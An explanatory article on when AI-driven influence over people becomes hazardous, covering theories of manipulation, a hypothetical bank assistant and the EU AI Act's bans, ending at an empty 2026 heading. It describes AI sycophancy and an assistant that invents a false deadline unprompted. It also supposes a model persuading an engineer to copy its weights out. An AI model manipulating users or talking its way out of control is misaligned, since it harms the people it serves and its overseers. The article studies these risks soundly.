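# When AI-enabled influence over people becomes hazardous

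## Influence, persuasion and hazard

AI-enabled influence is a change in what a person believes, feels or does that an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes and that would not have happened otherwise. The system may be a chatbot, a companion app, a customer service agent, or a program that writes messages for a political campaign or a fraudster. Gausen defines influence in much the same way in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK's AI Security Institute. The definition covers both good advice and swindles.

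Most influence does no damage. Klenk (2025) notes in *The Ethics of Generative AI* that humans, as social animals, rely on each other's influence, even though the same abilities let them trick one another. In the *International AI Safety Report*, written with guidance from over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge much of the influence of AI-generated content to be benign or even beneficial. One of their examples is an experiment by Costello and colleagues, in which 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a chatbot for three rounds. Belief fell by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect was still there two months later. Few people would call that conversation a hazard, but philosophers, regulators and AI researchers disagree about what would make it one.

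### The forms influence takes

Influence is the broadest term. It requires neither a message nor an intention. A neighbour's new solar panels can lead a household to look up prices for its own, even if the neighbour didn't intend to influence anyone.

Persuasion is influence through communication. Bengio and colleagues count rational argument, emotional appeals and appeals to authority as persuasion, but not force or coercion. A charity collector who describes a flooded village and asks for ten pounds is using persuasion.

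Rational persuasion is persuasion by relevant facts and sound reasons that the person can examine. A mechanic uses it when she shows a customer his worn brake pad next to a new one. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, adds two conditions. The persuader must be open about their goal, and the persuasion must succeed only if the evidence stands up to the other person's scrutiny. The mechanic's customer knows that she sells brake pads, and he can have another garage check the old one.

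Manipulation bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning. A father manipulates his daughter when he responds to her plan to move abroad by sighing and mentioning his heart. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) lists ten everyday tactics, including guilt trips like this one, charm, nagging, peer pressure, and making someone doubt her own judgement so that she relies on the manipulator's. Philosophers dispute the exact definition. Some describe manipulation as bypassing reason, others as trickery or pressure, and a minority doubt that any single definition will fit.

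Deception means causing a false belief on purpose, as when a car dealer winds back an odometer before a sale. Akbulut and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation. This fits the dealer's case, because even a buyer who reasons flawlessly about the car is relying on a number the dealer falsified.

Coercion changes a person's options. An employer who tells a cleaner to work the weekend unpaid or lose her job is coercing her, and she may be thinking clearly when she gives in. The philosopher Joseph Raz contrasted this with manipulation, which distorts how a person chooses among options without changing the options themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion uses the word narrowly, excluding mere disapproval, emotional manipulation and wheedling. The boundaries are gradual, however. The philosopher Joel Feinberg placed the ways of getting someone to act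 on a spectrum of force, with outright compulsion at one end, coercion further along, and manipulation, persuasion, enticement and simple requests towards the other end.

Nudging means arranging how a choice is presented so that people lean towards one option, without taking any option away. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who introduced the term, had in mind nudges towards better choices. A standard example is a cafeteria manager who puts fruit at eye level. A harder case is a surgeon who tells a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate. Some evidence suggests that patients agree more readily when told this than when told that it has a 10% fatality rate, although the two figures mean the same thing.

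Whether a nudge like the surgeon's counts as manipulation is unsettled. Defenders point out that she has to put the number one way or the other, and that something has to sit at eye level in the cafeteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that passengers on a packed subway train cannot help bumping into each other, but that does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door as it closes to make him late for the interview. An AI assistant also has to mention some option first and word it somehow, but this does not settle whether a particular wording is fair. Accuracy does not entirely settle it either, since a speaker can mislead with true statements by choosing which ones to make.

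Gausen divides AI systems' ability to influence people into deception, persuasion and what she calls relationship-seeking, meaning output that encourages users to treat the system as a social partner, for instance by mirroring their emotions. In practice these forms mix. A system may lie to win a user over, or use rapport to persuade her more effectively. Relationship-seeking has no obvious place among the older terms, since it need not contain a false statement or an argument, and its effect may show only later, in how readily the user accepts the system's later output.

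### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between hazard, harm and risk, which people use interchangeably in ordinary speech. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and harm is the damage itself. Risk is how much concern a hazard warrants, given how likely and severe the harm would be and how many people are exposed. A wet floor is a hazard whether or not anyone slips, but the risk is small in a locked cellar and considerable in a hospital corridor.

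The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has applied this vocabulary to AI. Its article *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, and an AI hazard as an event in which it could plausibly lead to harm. The article illustrates risk with a chemical plant, where the risk from an explosion is greater if the plant is in a densely populated area.

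The number of people exposed is especially important when the influence comes from AI. Suppose that a piece of financial advice leads one listener in ten thousand to lose her savings. If a human adviser gives it to two hundred clients, there is about a one-in-fifty chance that any of them will lose their savings. If an AI assistant gives it to half a million customers, about fifty can be expected to lose theirs. The hazard to each listener is the same, but the total risk is 2,500 times as large. Human advisers also make different mistakes from one another, whereas copies of one model are likely to repeat the same mistake. Multiplying the individual risk by the number of listeners works only if one person's loss does not depend on what the others do, which is no longer true when people act on the same advice at the same time.

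Defining a hazard as a potential source of harm leaves open what counts as harm. The OECD counts injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights and of laws that protect basic rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the wrong done to a person by the way someone influences her, regardless of the result. Outcome harm is the damage that follows from what she then believes or does. They hold that manipulation always involves process harm, but causes outcome harm only if it works and the resulting change is against the person's interests. If the daughter stays home because of her father's sigh, and would have been miserable abroad, he has caused her process harm but no outcome harm. Whether his sigh was a hazard depends on whether process harm counts, and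 much of the disagreement over AI influence starts with that question.

### Where the influence comes from

AI influence has three sources, and the same words on a screen may come from any of them.

A person may use AI as a tool to influence others. Criminals have cloned voices and faked video to get money from their victims. Bengio and colleagues mention executives who authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters, and ordinary people who sent smaller sums to someone posing as a loved one. In such cases the intention is human and usually easy to identify. Honest persuaders use AI too, such as a charity that has a chatbot explain its work to donors.

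Some companies steer their users by tuning products, including AI companions, to keep people engaged. Several studies cited by Bengio and colleagues found that such products can foster psychological dependence or reinforce harmful beliefs. A company can cause these harms without intending to if it adjusts a product to increase the time people spend with it and doesn't closely examine why that time went up.

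A model may also steer people without anyone asking it to. The familiar example is sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter or agree with their users even when that means giving inaccurate or harmful information. Klenk distinguishes this from people using AI to deceive, because there may be no human intention behind the influence, and the usual terms of blame then hardly apply. He also warns against relying on good aims, since a system meant to improve someone's health or learning may still use manipulative means.

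The line between a model that is instructed to manipulate people and one that isn't can be thin. In one experimental condition, Akbulut and colleagues gave a model the covert goal of moving participants towards a particular choice, without telling it to use manipulative techniques. They also instructed it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The researchers set the goal, but any manipulation in that condition came from the model. A business that tells its AI assistant to raise sales without specifying how is in a similar position.

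The remedy depends on the source of the influence. Police can pursue a fraudster and a regulator can fine a company, but nobody can correct unintended influence until testing reveals it.

Several developments have made these hazards pressing. According to Bengio and colleagues, hundreds of millions of people encounter AI-generated content every day. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems are now more persuasive in text conversation than elite debaters and professional canvassers, although most of the effect had faded months later. Gausen points to reported cases of suicide, fraud and conspiracy belief after contact with AI systems, but adds that researchers do not yet understand the causal links well. She also regards influence as a step in other dangers. For example, a model could get its weights, the learned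 numbers that make it work, out of a secure computer by persuading an engineer to copy them, without hacking the computer.

### A bank's assistant and a retired customer

A hypothetical case helps separate the disagreements. A bank runs an AI assistant that talks to customers about their accounts. A retired customer asks it what she should do with her savings. The conversation could go five ways.

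- **(A)** The assistant recommends one of the bank's funds and gives accurate reasons. It also tells her that the bank earns a fee if she invests.
- **(B)** The assistant recommends a fund that suits her. To get her to move, it tells her that the offer closes tonight, which is an invention. She moves her money and is better off for it.
- **(C)** The assistant gives accurate reasons for a five-year account that pays a higher rate. She agrees, and locks up money that she needs for care.
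- **(D)** The assistant urges her to hide some of her income from the tax authority. It tells her nothing false.
- **(E)** The assistant warns her, accurately, that savings above the insured limit would be at risk if the bank failed. It gives half a million depositors the same warning in one afternoon, and they withdraw their money together. The bank has lent most of that money out and cannot pay them all at once.

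The variants separate features that real cases often combine. In B, a trick leads to a good result, while the reasons given in C are honest but lead to a bad one. In E, the warning would have been a reasonable precaution if only one depositor had heard it.

Any of the three sources could be behind these conversations, and the customer would read the same words in each case. A branch manager chasing a bonus could have written the invented deadline in B into the assistant's instructions. The bank could have tuned the assistant to sell more funds, which led it to create false urgency. Or the model could have produced the deadline unprompted, having learned from sales talk in its training data that deadlines hurry people.

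There are five views on which of these conversations are hazardous, and why. On the first, influence is hazardous whenever it bypasses a person's judgement, even if the person benefits. On the second, it is hazardous when the person influenced ends up harmed. On the third, it is hazardous when it amounts to inducement to unlawful conduct, meaning that the system urges, advises or encourages someone to break the law. On the fourth, it is hazardous when it damages preference-aggregating institutions, which turn many people's choices into one result, such as elections, markets, opinion surveys and public consultations. On the fifth, whether it is hazardous depends on the norms of the setting, which may come from law, a profession or a culture. The views are compatible, and a person may hold several. For example, a banking regulator could object to the invented deadline because it is a trick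 and to the locked-up savings because the customer cannot pay for her care.

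## The view that bypassing a person's judgement is enough

In variant B of the savings case, the assistant invents a deadline, and the customer moves her money and earns more interest as a result. On the view that bypassing judgement is enough, the assistant has still wronged her, because the false deadline made her hurry and so the decision was less her own than it seemed to her.

### Losing authorship of a decision

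Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue for this view in *Online Manipulation* with an example. A woman loves martinis, worries about her weight, and agrees that she shouldn't spend the evening drinking. Her friends post articles about the calories in alcohol where they expect her to see them. She reads the articles and stays sober, but never learns of the plan. By her own standards, she has made a better decision than she would have alone. Susser and colleagues hold that her friends still manipulated her, and that she would feel manipulated if she found out why they had posted the articles.

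Susser and colleagues explain the wrong of hidden influence as a loss of authorship. Nobody decides free of all influence, so people are only ever part authors of their actions. A decision is someone's own when she acts on reasons that she recognises and accepts as hers. If she knows that another person is trying to sway her, she can take that into account by asking what he stands to gain or by guarding against him. Hidden influence takes that chance away. Coercion doesn't, because a person with a gun to her head knows exactly why she obeys. Some people have refused even under threat of death, such as the Germans who would not give up their Jewish neighbours. Susser and colleagues conclude only that coercion damages something different, not that it is milder.

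A rival explanation is that manipulators usually want what is bad for their targets. The legal scholar Ryan Calo thinks online influence should cause concern when the influencer's interests diverge from the consumer's. Diverging interests explain most of the worrying cases, but not the case of the martini friends, who wanted what the woman wanted. In the companion article *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) accept that manipulation can cost people money, but they call the challenge to people's autonomy the deeper harm.

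### Three theories of manipulation

The view needs an account of what it means to bypass someone's judgement, and philosophers have offered several.

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally hidden influence on a person's decisions. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that it is hard to say what must not be hidden. Gruesome pictures on cigarette packets put people off smoking, but governments don't print an explanation of the psychology beside them. Susser and colleagues reply that people only need a rough understanding of the influence. Smokers can guess that health officials want to inform and frighten them. The influence would count as hidden if it turned out that the alcohol industry had bribed the officials to drive smokers to drink.

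The theory may be too broad. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, mentions a nurse assisting at an operation who influences the patient without the patient noticing, but who manipulates nobody. The requirement of intended secrecy excludes her, since she isn't hiding anything. It less clearly excludes the friends in the martini example. If they are manipulators, so is a man who leaves a leaflet about hearing aids on his father's kitchen table. The friends passed on information that was directly relevant to the decision, and many people would call that tact.

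Guilt trips suggest that the theory is also too narrow. In a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father Mike considers dangerous. All weekend he tells her that he and her mother will be sick with fear, and she cancels. Mike does this openly. Susser and colleagues answer that Janice either couldn't resist, in which case Mike coerced her, or could have resisted and gave in to a bad reason. In both cases, they argue, she still made the decision herself.

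That answer assumes that awareness gives a person back her control, but it may not. Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues (2023) note in *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* that people who know about a nudge can still respond to it. Klenk gives the example of a woman who works in online marketing. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she starts seeing adverts for baby products across the internet. She knows exactly why and does her best to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

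Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, it stops being manipulation once the victim sees through it, and the obvious remedy is then to train the public to spot tricks rather than to restrain the people who use them. This is a fair objection to a definition that requires manipulation to succeed, but it has less force against what Susser and colleagues call manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A regulator can act against a practice even if some of its targets saw through it.

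Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, begins by observing that manipulation is common among people who would never assault or rob anyone. As Susser and colleagues summarise his theory, beliefs, desires and emotions are like levers with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, desires should aim at things the person has reason to want, and emotions should fit the situation. A manipulator pushes one of these levers away from its ideal setting. Liars do this to beliefs, tempters do it to desires, and a demagogue may do it to emotions by stirring up anger over nothing. On this theory, manipulation doesn't have to be secret, so it can include many guilt trips.

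Susser and colleagues find Noggle's theory too broad. Suppose that a different set of friends, who don't want to drink alone, parade martinis in front of someone who ought not to drink. They are creating a desire that she has reason not to have, so they are manipulating her on that theory. But she can see what they are doing, and if she takes a glass, she has given in to temptation and made a bad decision that is still her own.

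The theory can also miss cases, because the ideals that count are those the manipulator believes in. Mike sincerely thinks Janice ought to feel guilty. In his view he is correcting her emotions, so under the theory he isn't manipulating her. Barnhill avoids this by using ideals that serve the target's own interests, but then the friends who posted the articles don't count as manipulators, since they helped the woman towards a goal that was good for her.

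*The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (Noggle, 2026) discusses a later version of the theory, which defines manipulation as an attempt to get someone to make a mistake. According to *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024), the change was mainly meant to cover pressure. Someone who gives in to nagging against her better judgement has made a mistake even though nobody deceived her.

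In Klenk's own theory, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something and picks a means without caring whether it shows her any reasons she may have for doing so. The influence need not be secret or lead her into error. She may have excellent reasons, and he may know it, but he would have used the same means even if it had hidden them from her. Whether influence is manipulative therefore depends on why the influencer chose the means. A meditation app that sends reminders is manipulative if its designers chose them to keep people in the app, whatever the reminders reveal, but not if they chose them to show users why meditating is worthwhile.

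This covers a great deal, as Klenk admits, including many ordinary sales and much of what parents do with small children. It also seems to cover a job applicant who wears a new suit because suits impress interviewers, even though the suit shows them no reason to hire her. Klenk replies that manipulation, as he uses the word, isn't wrong by definition, and that whether a given case is wrong is a separate question. This reply protects his theory but weakens the view that bypassing judgement is enough, because if manipulation can be innocent, proving that a system manipulates people doesn't prove that it is a hazard.

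His theory can also be too narrow. Suppose a doctor wants a patient to understand why he should stop smoking. He won't listen, so she exaggerates his scan results to get him to take in the real evidence. She bypasses his judgement with a falsehood, but the theory doesn't cover her case, because she chose the exaggeration to show him his reasons and so isn't indifferent to them.

Some AI researchers respond by combining criteria. Kenton and colleagues count an influence as manipulation if it bypasses reason, tricks someone or puts pressure on them. They argue that a broad definition is safer, but concede that theirs may be too broad. Klenk objects that their definition has the errors of every criterion it includes. For example, people who follow a stranger's directions to the station don't deliberate much, but the stranger hasn't manipulated them.

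None of the theories gets every case right, but they agree on the central cases, such as a fraudster who texts a mother pretending to be her child and asks for money. They disagree about guilt trips, tact and salesmanship, and the view can't give a firm verdict on those until somebody settles the definition.

### When the influencer is a model

Two of the theories depend on what the manipulator intends. Susser and colleagues require someone who intends the influence to be hidden, and Noggle requires someone who intends to lead another person astray. Whether an AI model intends anything is disputed.

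The difficulty already arises with simpler software. Klenk describes automated A/B testing, in which a program shows visitors different versions of a web page and adopts the one that performs best. The winning version may contain a dark pattern, meaning a design that tricks users or wears them down, such as making a subscription exhausting to cancel. The site's owner wanted more sales and never planned to trick anyone. A chatbot that has learned what makes customers buy may use a trick that nobody chose.

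Klenk's theory handles this better because it is based on what a feature is for, not what anyone intended. If a "watch next" button serves to keep people watching rather than to give them reasons, it is manipulative whoever designed it. Klenk recognises that the same reasoning could condemn everything a language model writes, on the grounds that none of its output has the function of revealing reasons. The theory would then put sound medical advice in the same category as a romance scam, which would not help anyone trying to build a better system.

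Manipulation can also be defined by starting with the victim. Klenk argues in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022) that a person's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it, and that technology can enable an injustice without having any intentions. The dispute is then about what counts as an injustice.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, divide the problem along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

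A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it gets in training. A causal influence diagram, which links the system's decisions to the facts they affect and to the reward, can reveal such incentives. If a path runs from a decision through a person's state of mind to the reward, the system has an incentive to control that state of mind. For example, a recommender system trained to maximise only the immediate reward from each post gains nothing by changing what a user will be like tomorrow, but one trained to maximise the sum of current and future rewards gains by moving her into states in which clicks are easier to get. Chatbots trained on human approval have a similar incentive to win that approval by any available means, which could include sounding authoritative when they are wrong.

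An incentive to manipulate doesn't prove that a model manipulates, because training may never find the strategy that would be rewarded. A model can also learn manipulative behaviour without such an incentive, by imitating the novels and web pages in its training data.

Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if its behaviour can be understood as planning towards an objective. They stress that they are not making a claim about whether machines have minds. Under one proposed test, a system intends an action if it had alternatives and the action was at least as good as any of them by the system's own objectives and model of the world. This test is hard to apply to a language model because its picture of the world is hidden in its weights. A behavioural test looks more practical. Researchers could change the circumstances so that the system's usual approach no longer influences people,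 then watch whether it finds another way to influence them. If it does, the influence was probably not an accident.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking people whether they were aware is unreliable, because the question itself can prompt them to say yes, and even the system's designers may not understand what it does. Researchers also have to decide what people need to know: that they are dealing with an AI, what it is optimising for, or how it was trained.

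To judge whether influence has harmed someone, we have to compare how they fared with how they would have fared otherwise. For a news feed, "otherwise" could mean posts in chronological order, a competitor's feed or no feed at all, and the answer differs for each. People also disagree on political grounds about whether a feed harms someone by moving their politics to the left or right.

Of the four, incentive is the easiest to establish for a system whose intentions are disputed. An investigator with access can examine how people built and trained the system without taking a position on machine minds, although a correct diagram may be hard to draw. An incentive shows only that manipulation would be advantageous. Experiments on users can establish covertness once researchers have decided what users must be unaware of. Experiments can also measure some harms, but on this view a system can wrong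 people without causing any further harm. In 2023, Carroll and colleagues found no consensus on what to measure to establish intent, or how to measure it.

A definition of manipulation that leaves out intent altogether seems too strict, because it would include a system that once hit on something covert and harmful while trying out random behaviour during training. Carroll and colleagues point out that counting all intentional influence by an AI as manipulation, as some researchers do, would include a tutoring program that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn more. For the view discussed here, the behavioural test may be good enough, because a system that keeps finding ways round people's judgement is dangerous to them whether or not it really intends to do that.

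### Process harm and its mechanisms

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, largely avoid the question of intent by classifying outputs rather than agents. They distinguish rationally persuasive output from manipulative output, both of which are likely to shape or reinforce what people believe, prefer or do. Rationally persuasive output gives evidence and sound reasons. Manipulative output exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's autonomy or the quality of their decision-making.

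Like Akbulut and colleagues, they hold that manipulation always causes process harm. Rational persuasion causes none, but it can still lead to outcome harm. An argument must suit its audience to count as rational persuasion, so a case made in technical language that the listener can't follow is manipulation, even if it looks like rational persuasion. Real conversations mix persuasion and manipulation. For example, a fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and shame a client about his body in the same session.

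El-Sayed and colleagues list six mechanisms by which generative AI can persuade, and rank them by how likely they are to cause process harm.

| Mechanism | Examples | Risk of process harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Posing as a human or an expert; passing off synthetic images as real | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Fearmongering, gaslighting, scapegoating, threats, pressure to conform | Higher |
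| Anthropomorphism, or human-like traits | Saying "I", using a human name, simulating emotion | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Flattery, mirroring, agreeing with whatever the user thinks | Intermediate |
| Altering the choice environment | Defaults, decoy options, cherry-picked facts | Intermediate |
| Personalisation | Adapting to the user's preferences, views, mood or personality | Lower |

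Personalisation ranks last because tailoring an argument can show respect for the listener, such as by telling someone in a hurry about a train's speed and someone worried about the climate about its emissions. But personalisation makes other mechanisms more effective, for instance by directing frightening messages at anxious people. Trust and rapport rank higher because a system that acts like a friend may create the illusion that it has feelings for the user. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the ranking is inexact. They based it on their reading of the literature on persuasion, not on measured harm, though researchers have since begun to measure how often models produce such cues.

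They give five reasons for focusing on process. Conversations with AI are long and reciprocal, so manipulation can proceed in small steps that nobody notices. People agree more readily that manipulation is harmful than that many outcomes are. Developers can act on process immediately, whereas outcomes have many causes. Technology companies have mostly neglected process. Finally, manipulated people are more likely to choose badly, so reducing manipulation should also reduce harmful outcomes.

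These are good reasons for a developer to work on manipulation, but most of them don't show that bypassing judgement is wrong in itself. The last one appeals to outcomes, so someone who cares only about whether people end up harmed could accept it and treat manipulation as an early warning sign. Agreement that manipulation is harmful comes closest to supporting the view, but it has limits. Klenk cites studies by Osman and Bechlivanidis, which found that how serious people judge manipulation to be varies with the context. Klenk adds that the supposed damage to autonomy still lacks empirical support. The main support for the view remains the martini case and others like it, in which people feel wronged despite having lost nothing.

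### Trivial tricks and ruinous arguments

If decent people manipulate their friends and relatives all the time, calling manipulation a hazard can seem absurd. Nobody needs protection from a boy who bypasses his mother's judgement by pouting until she buys him an ice cream.

Defenders of the view usually reply that manipulation is a pro tanto wrong, meaning that it always counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it. Sunstein's example is a hidden manipulation that frees a kidnapping victim. Susser and colleagues agree that it might be justified but insist that it still does real harm, which has to be weighed. The boy's pout does very little harm, so it is a hazard with hardly any risk, like the wet floor in the locked cellar.

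Small manipulations often matter because they are repeated. When Uber drivers tried to log off, the app sometimes told them they were ten dollars away from a round-looking total such as $330. Susser and colleagues cite this as an attempt to exploit people's preoccupation with goals. One such message is about as serious as pouting, but a company can send it to an entire workforce at the end of every shift, and an AI system can adjust the wording for each driver.

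The reply works, but it changes "enough" to mean enough to make an influence a hazard. Showing that the influence should be forbidden also requires knowing how many people it reaches and how badly it impairs their thinking. Lawmakers may require more, as the European Union does by banning manipulative AI only when it has caused or is likely to cause significant harm.

The opposite objection is that honest argument can harm people without bypassing their judgement. El-Sayed and colleagues themselves give several examples. In one, an AI system gives someone sound reasons to eat more healthily, and she develops an eating disorder. In another, someone persuades a carer to give a child a nutritious meal, and neither of them knows that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

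A defender can say that these harms belong to a different category, since the view claims only that bypassing judgement is sufficient for a hazard, not that it is necessary. This is consistent, but it means the view can't serve as a complete test. A developer could remove every manipulative technique from a model, and the model would still talk some people into disastrous decisions.

The other reply is that many ruinous arguments were less honest than that. Carroll and colleagues point out that someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can tell her about recent crashes that really happened. El-Sayed and colleagues include cherry-picking in their list of mechanisms, so the view does cover the plane case. This reply doesn't help with the allergic child, because nobody in that case withheld anything.

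### What the view says about the savings case

On this view, B is clearly wrong, at least if a branch manager wrote the deadline into the assistant's instructions. The customer knows that the assistant wants her to move her money but is wrong about why she must hurry, and Susser and colleagues count being misled about the means of influence as manipulation. It is also manipulation on Noggle's theory, because the manager has given her a false belief. Klenk would add that the manager chose the deadline because deadlines work. Her higher return may make the wrong easier to forgive, but it does not reduce the process harm.

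If the model came up with the deadline by itself, no one is obviously to blame under Noggle's theory. The definition that El-Sayed and colleagues use still applies, because the output misrepresents information in a way likely to degrade her decision, regardless of who or what intended that effect.

C is harder because the assistant gave the customer accurate reasons for choosing the five-year account, she could examine them, and she agreed. If it knew that she was about to need care and kept quiet about the penalty for early withdrawal, it cherry-picked, which can count as bypassing her judgement. If it didn't know but could easily have asked, the objection is weaker, because failing to ask a question is careless but doesn't obviously bypass anyone's reasoning. If it explained the penalty and asked about her plans, but she didn't mention care because she didn't yet know that she would need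 it, then the assistant persuaded her rationally. On this view, nothing went wrong in that conversation, even though she can't pay for her care.

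## The view that harm to the person influenced is what matters

For someone who cares mainly about how people fare, influence becomes hazardous when it is likely to harm the person influenced, whether or not it is honest. They will find variant C, in which honest advice leaves the customer unable to pay for her care, more worrying than variant B, in which a lie earns her more interest.

### Harm as a setback to interests

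The view has its roots in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others, not merely for that adult's own good. Someone who talks a widow into a worthless investment is harming another person, so Mill's principle allows society to stop him. But the principle doesn't cover all ruinous advice. Mill exempted conduct that affects other people only with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent", and he thought people should generally be free to recommend whatever others are free to do.

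Mill was unsure how to treat advisers who profit from what they recommend. A friend who suggests an evening of cards gains nothing from it, but the keeper of a gambling house profits from other people's losses. Mill saw arguments on both sides and declined to decide whether society may punish the keeper while leaving the gamblers alone. An AI assistant whose advice earns fees for a bank is more like the keeper than the friend.

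Joel Feinberg, who also proposed the spectrum of force, gave a more exact account of harm in *Harm to Others* (1984). A person has an interest in something if she stands to gain or lose by how it turns out. Harming her means setting back such an interest, so that it is in a worse state than it would otherwise have been. Feinberg distinguished the welfare interests that almost any life requires, such as health and enough money to live on, from more personal aims, such as finishing a novel. Unpleasant experiences don't always set back an interest. For example, a bus passenger may dislike sitting beside someone eating a foul-smelling lunch for half an hour, but it doesn't make his life go worse.

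Feinberg added that, for the purposes of criminal law, a setback to a person's interests counts as harm only if it also wrongs the person. A baker who opens a better shop across the street from a rival sets back his interests without violating his rights. The view discussed here requires only the setback, because advice can be hazardous even if the adviser did nothing wrong.

Judging influence by the harm it does to the person influenced has much in its favour. It explains why a fraudster's text to a worried mother is more serious than a boy's pout. Both bypass someone's judgement, but the mother may lose thousands of euros. The standard also covers honest advice that ends badly, such as sound reasons for healthier eating that lead someone to develop an eating disorder. Investigators can look for evidence of harm in bank statements and hospital records without first deciding what manipulation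 is or whether a model can intend it.

The martini drinker whose friends secretly kept her sober is a problem for the view. A defender can say that they did her no harm and that her annoyance on finding out is like the smell on the bus. Or he can add autonomy to the list of interests and say that her friends harmed her by setting it back. But then every act of manipulation would be harmful by definition, and the view would no longer differ from its rival about B. To keep the two views separate, defenders have to accept that some manipulation does no harm worth worrying about.

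### The EU ban, condition by condition

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans manipulative AI only where it has caused significant harm or is reasonably likely to (Article 5(1)(a)). The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, set out four conditions that must all hold for the ban to apply, and require a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series of articles from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, counts this link as a fifth condition. A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

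The first condition is that someone places the system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it. This covers both the company that develops the system (the "provider" in the Act) and the organisation that uses it (the "deployer"). In the savings case, the bank and the developer of its assistant could both be liable. General-purpose chatbots are not exempt, and the Commission expects their providers to build in safeguards against manipulation before release.

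Next, the system must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. An image that flashes by too quickly to notice is subliminal, background audio that makes users anxious can be manipulative, and a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice is deceptive. *Recital 29*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, includes techniques that people notice but cannot resist, so the ban doesn't depend on the theory that manipulation must be hidden.

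Although the ban uses the word "purposefully", the European Commission says it can apply even if a model learned manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it to. The Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulative behaviour if the company took suitable precautions. It may also excuse a chatbot's factual errors if the provider warned users about them and the system isn't meant for sensitive settings such as health or elections.

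The third condition is a material distortion of behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that she decides something she otherwise wouldn't have. An informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and possibly how the system may be affecting her. Authorities normally consider how the technique would affect an average member of the group it targets, but they can consider the effect on a particular person if the messages were tailored to her. As in consumer law, they need to show only that the technique is likely to have this effect.

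The distortion can be either the "objective" or the "effect" of the technique, so the ban does not require intent. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission's original proposal covered only systems intended to change behaviour, and lawmakers added the word "effect" later. In one of the Commission's examples, a company builds a chatbot to help people live healthily, but the chatbot exploits some users' weaknesses and gets them to exercise without rest or water. The ban applies if the company could reasonably have expected heart attacks and took no suitable precautions. This avoids the question of whether machines have intentions, which was a problem for several theories of manipulation.

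The fourth condition is significant harm, which may be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The harm can fall on the person influenced or on others, so the Act reaches further than the view discussed here. Whether harm is significant depends on several factors that the European Commission lists:

- **Severity.** Losing €3,000 is worse than losing €30.
- **Context and cumulative effect.** The same €3,000 hurts more if the person is already in debt or has had three such losses this year.
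- **Scale and intensity.** Authorities consider how many people suffer the harm and how badly.
- **Vulnerability.** Something most adults would get over may be significant for a child, an older person or someone with a disability.
- **Duration and reversibility.** Lasting or irreversible harm usually counts. Brief, reversible harm may not, unless it happens often.

Finally, the technique must change the person's behaviour, and that change must cause the harm. Whether this causal link is established depends partly on what the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen. The Commission excludes causes outside the system that a company could neither foresee nor control, such as events in a user's private life that make him depressed. Causation may be the hardest part to prove, because the users most likely to be harmed often have several problems at once, as the lawsuits over self-harm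 show.

### Age, disability and hardship

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It too requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. It also doesn't require an impaired ability to make an informed decision because, as the European Commission explains, people in these groups may already be less able to make one. The Commission's examples include a toy that praises a child for climbing furniture and handling sharp objects, and a program that aims advertisements for predatory financial products at desperate people in poor postcodes.

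Article 5(1)(b) covers only the vulnerabilities it lists. Temporary unemployment or heavy debt may count as an economic situation, but loneliness doesn't, because anyone can be lonely. This omission is notable because companies sell AI companions to lonely people, although Article 5(1)(a) can still apply if a companion manipulates them. For the groups it does protect, Article 5(1)(b) is closer than Article 5(1)(a) to the view that harm is what matters, because it requires the exploitation of a weakness rather than the use of a trick.

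### Amendments and enforcement in 2026

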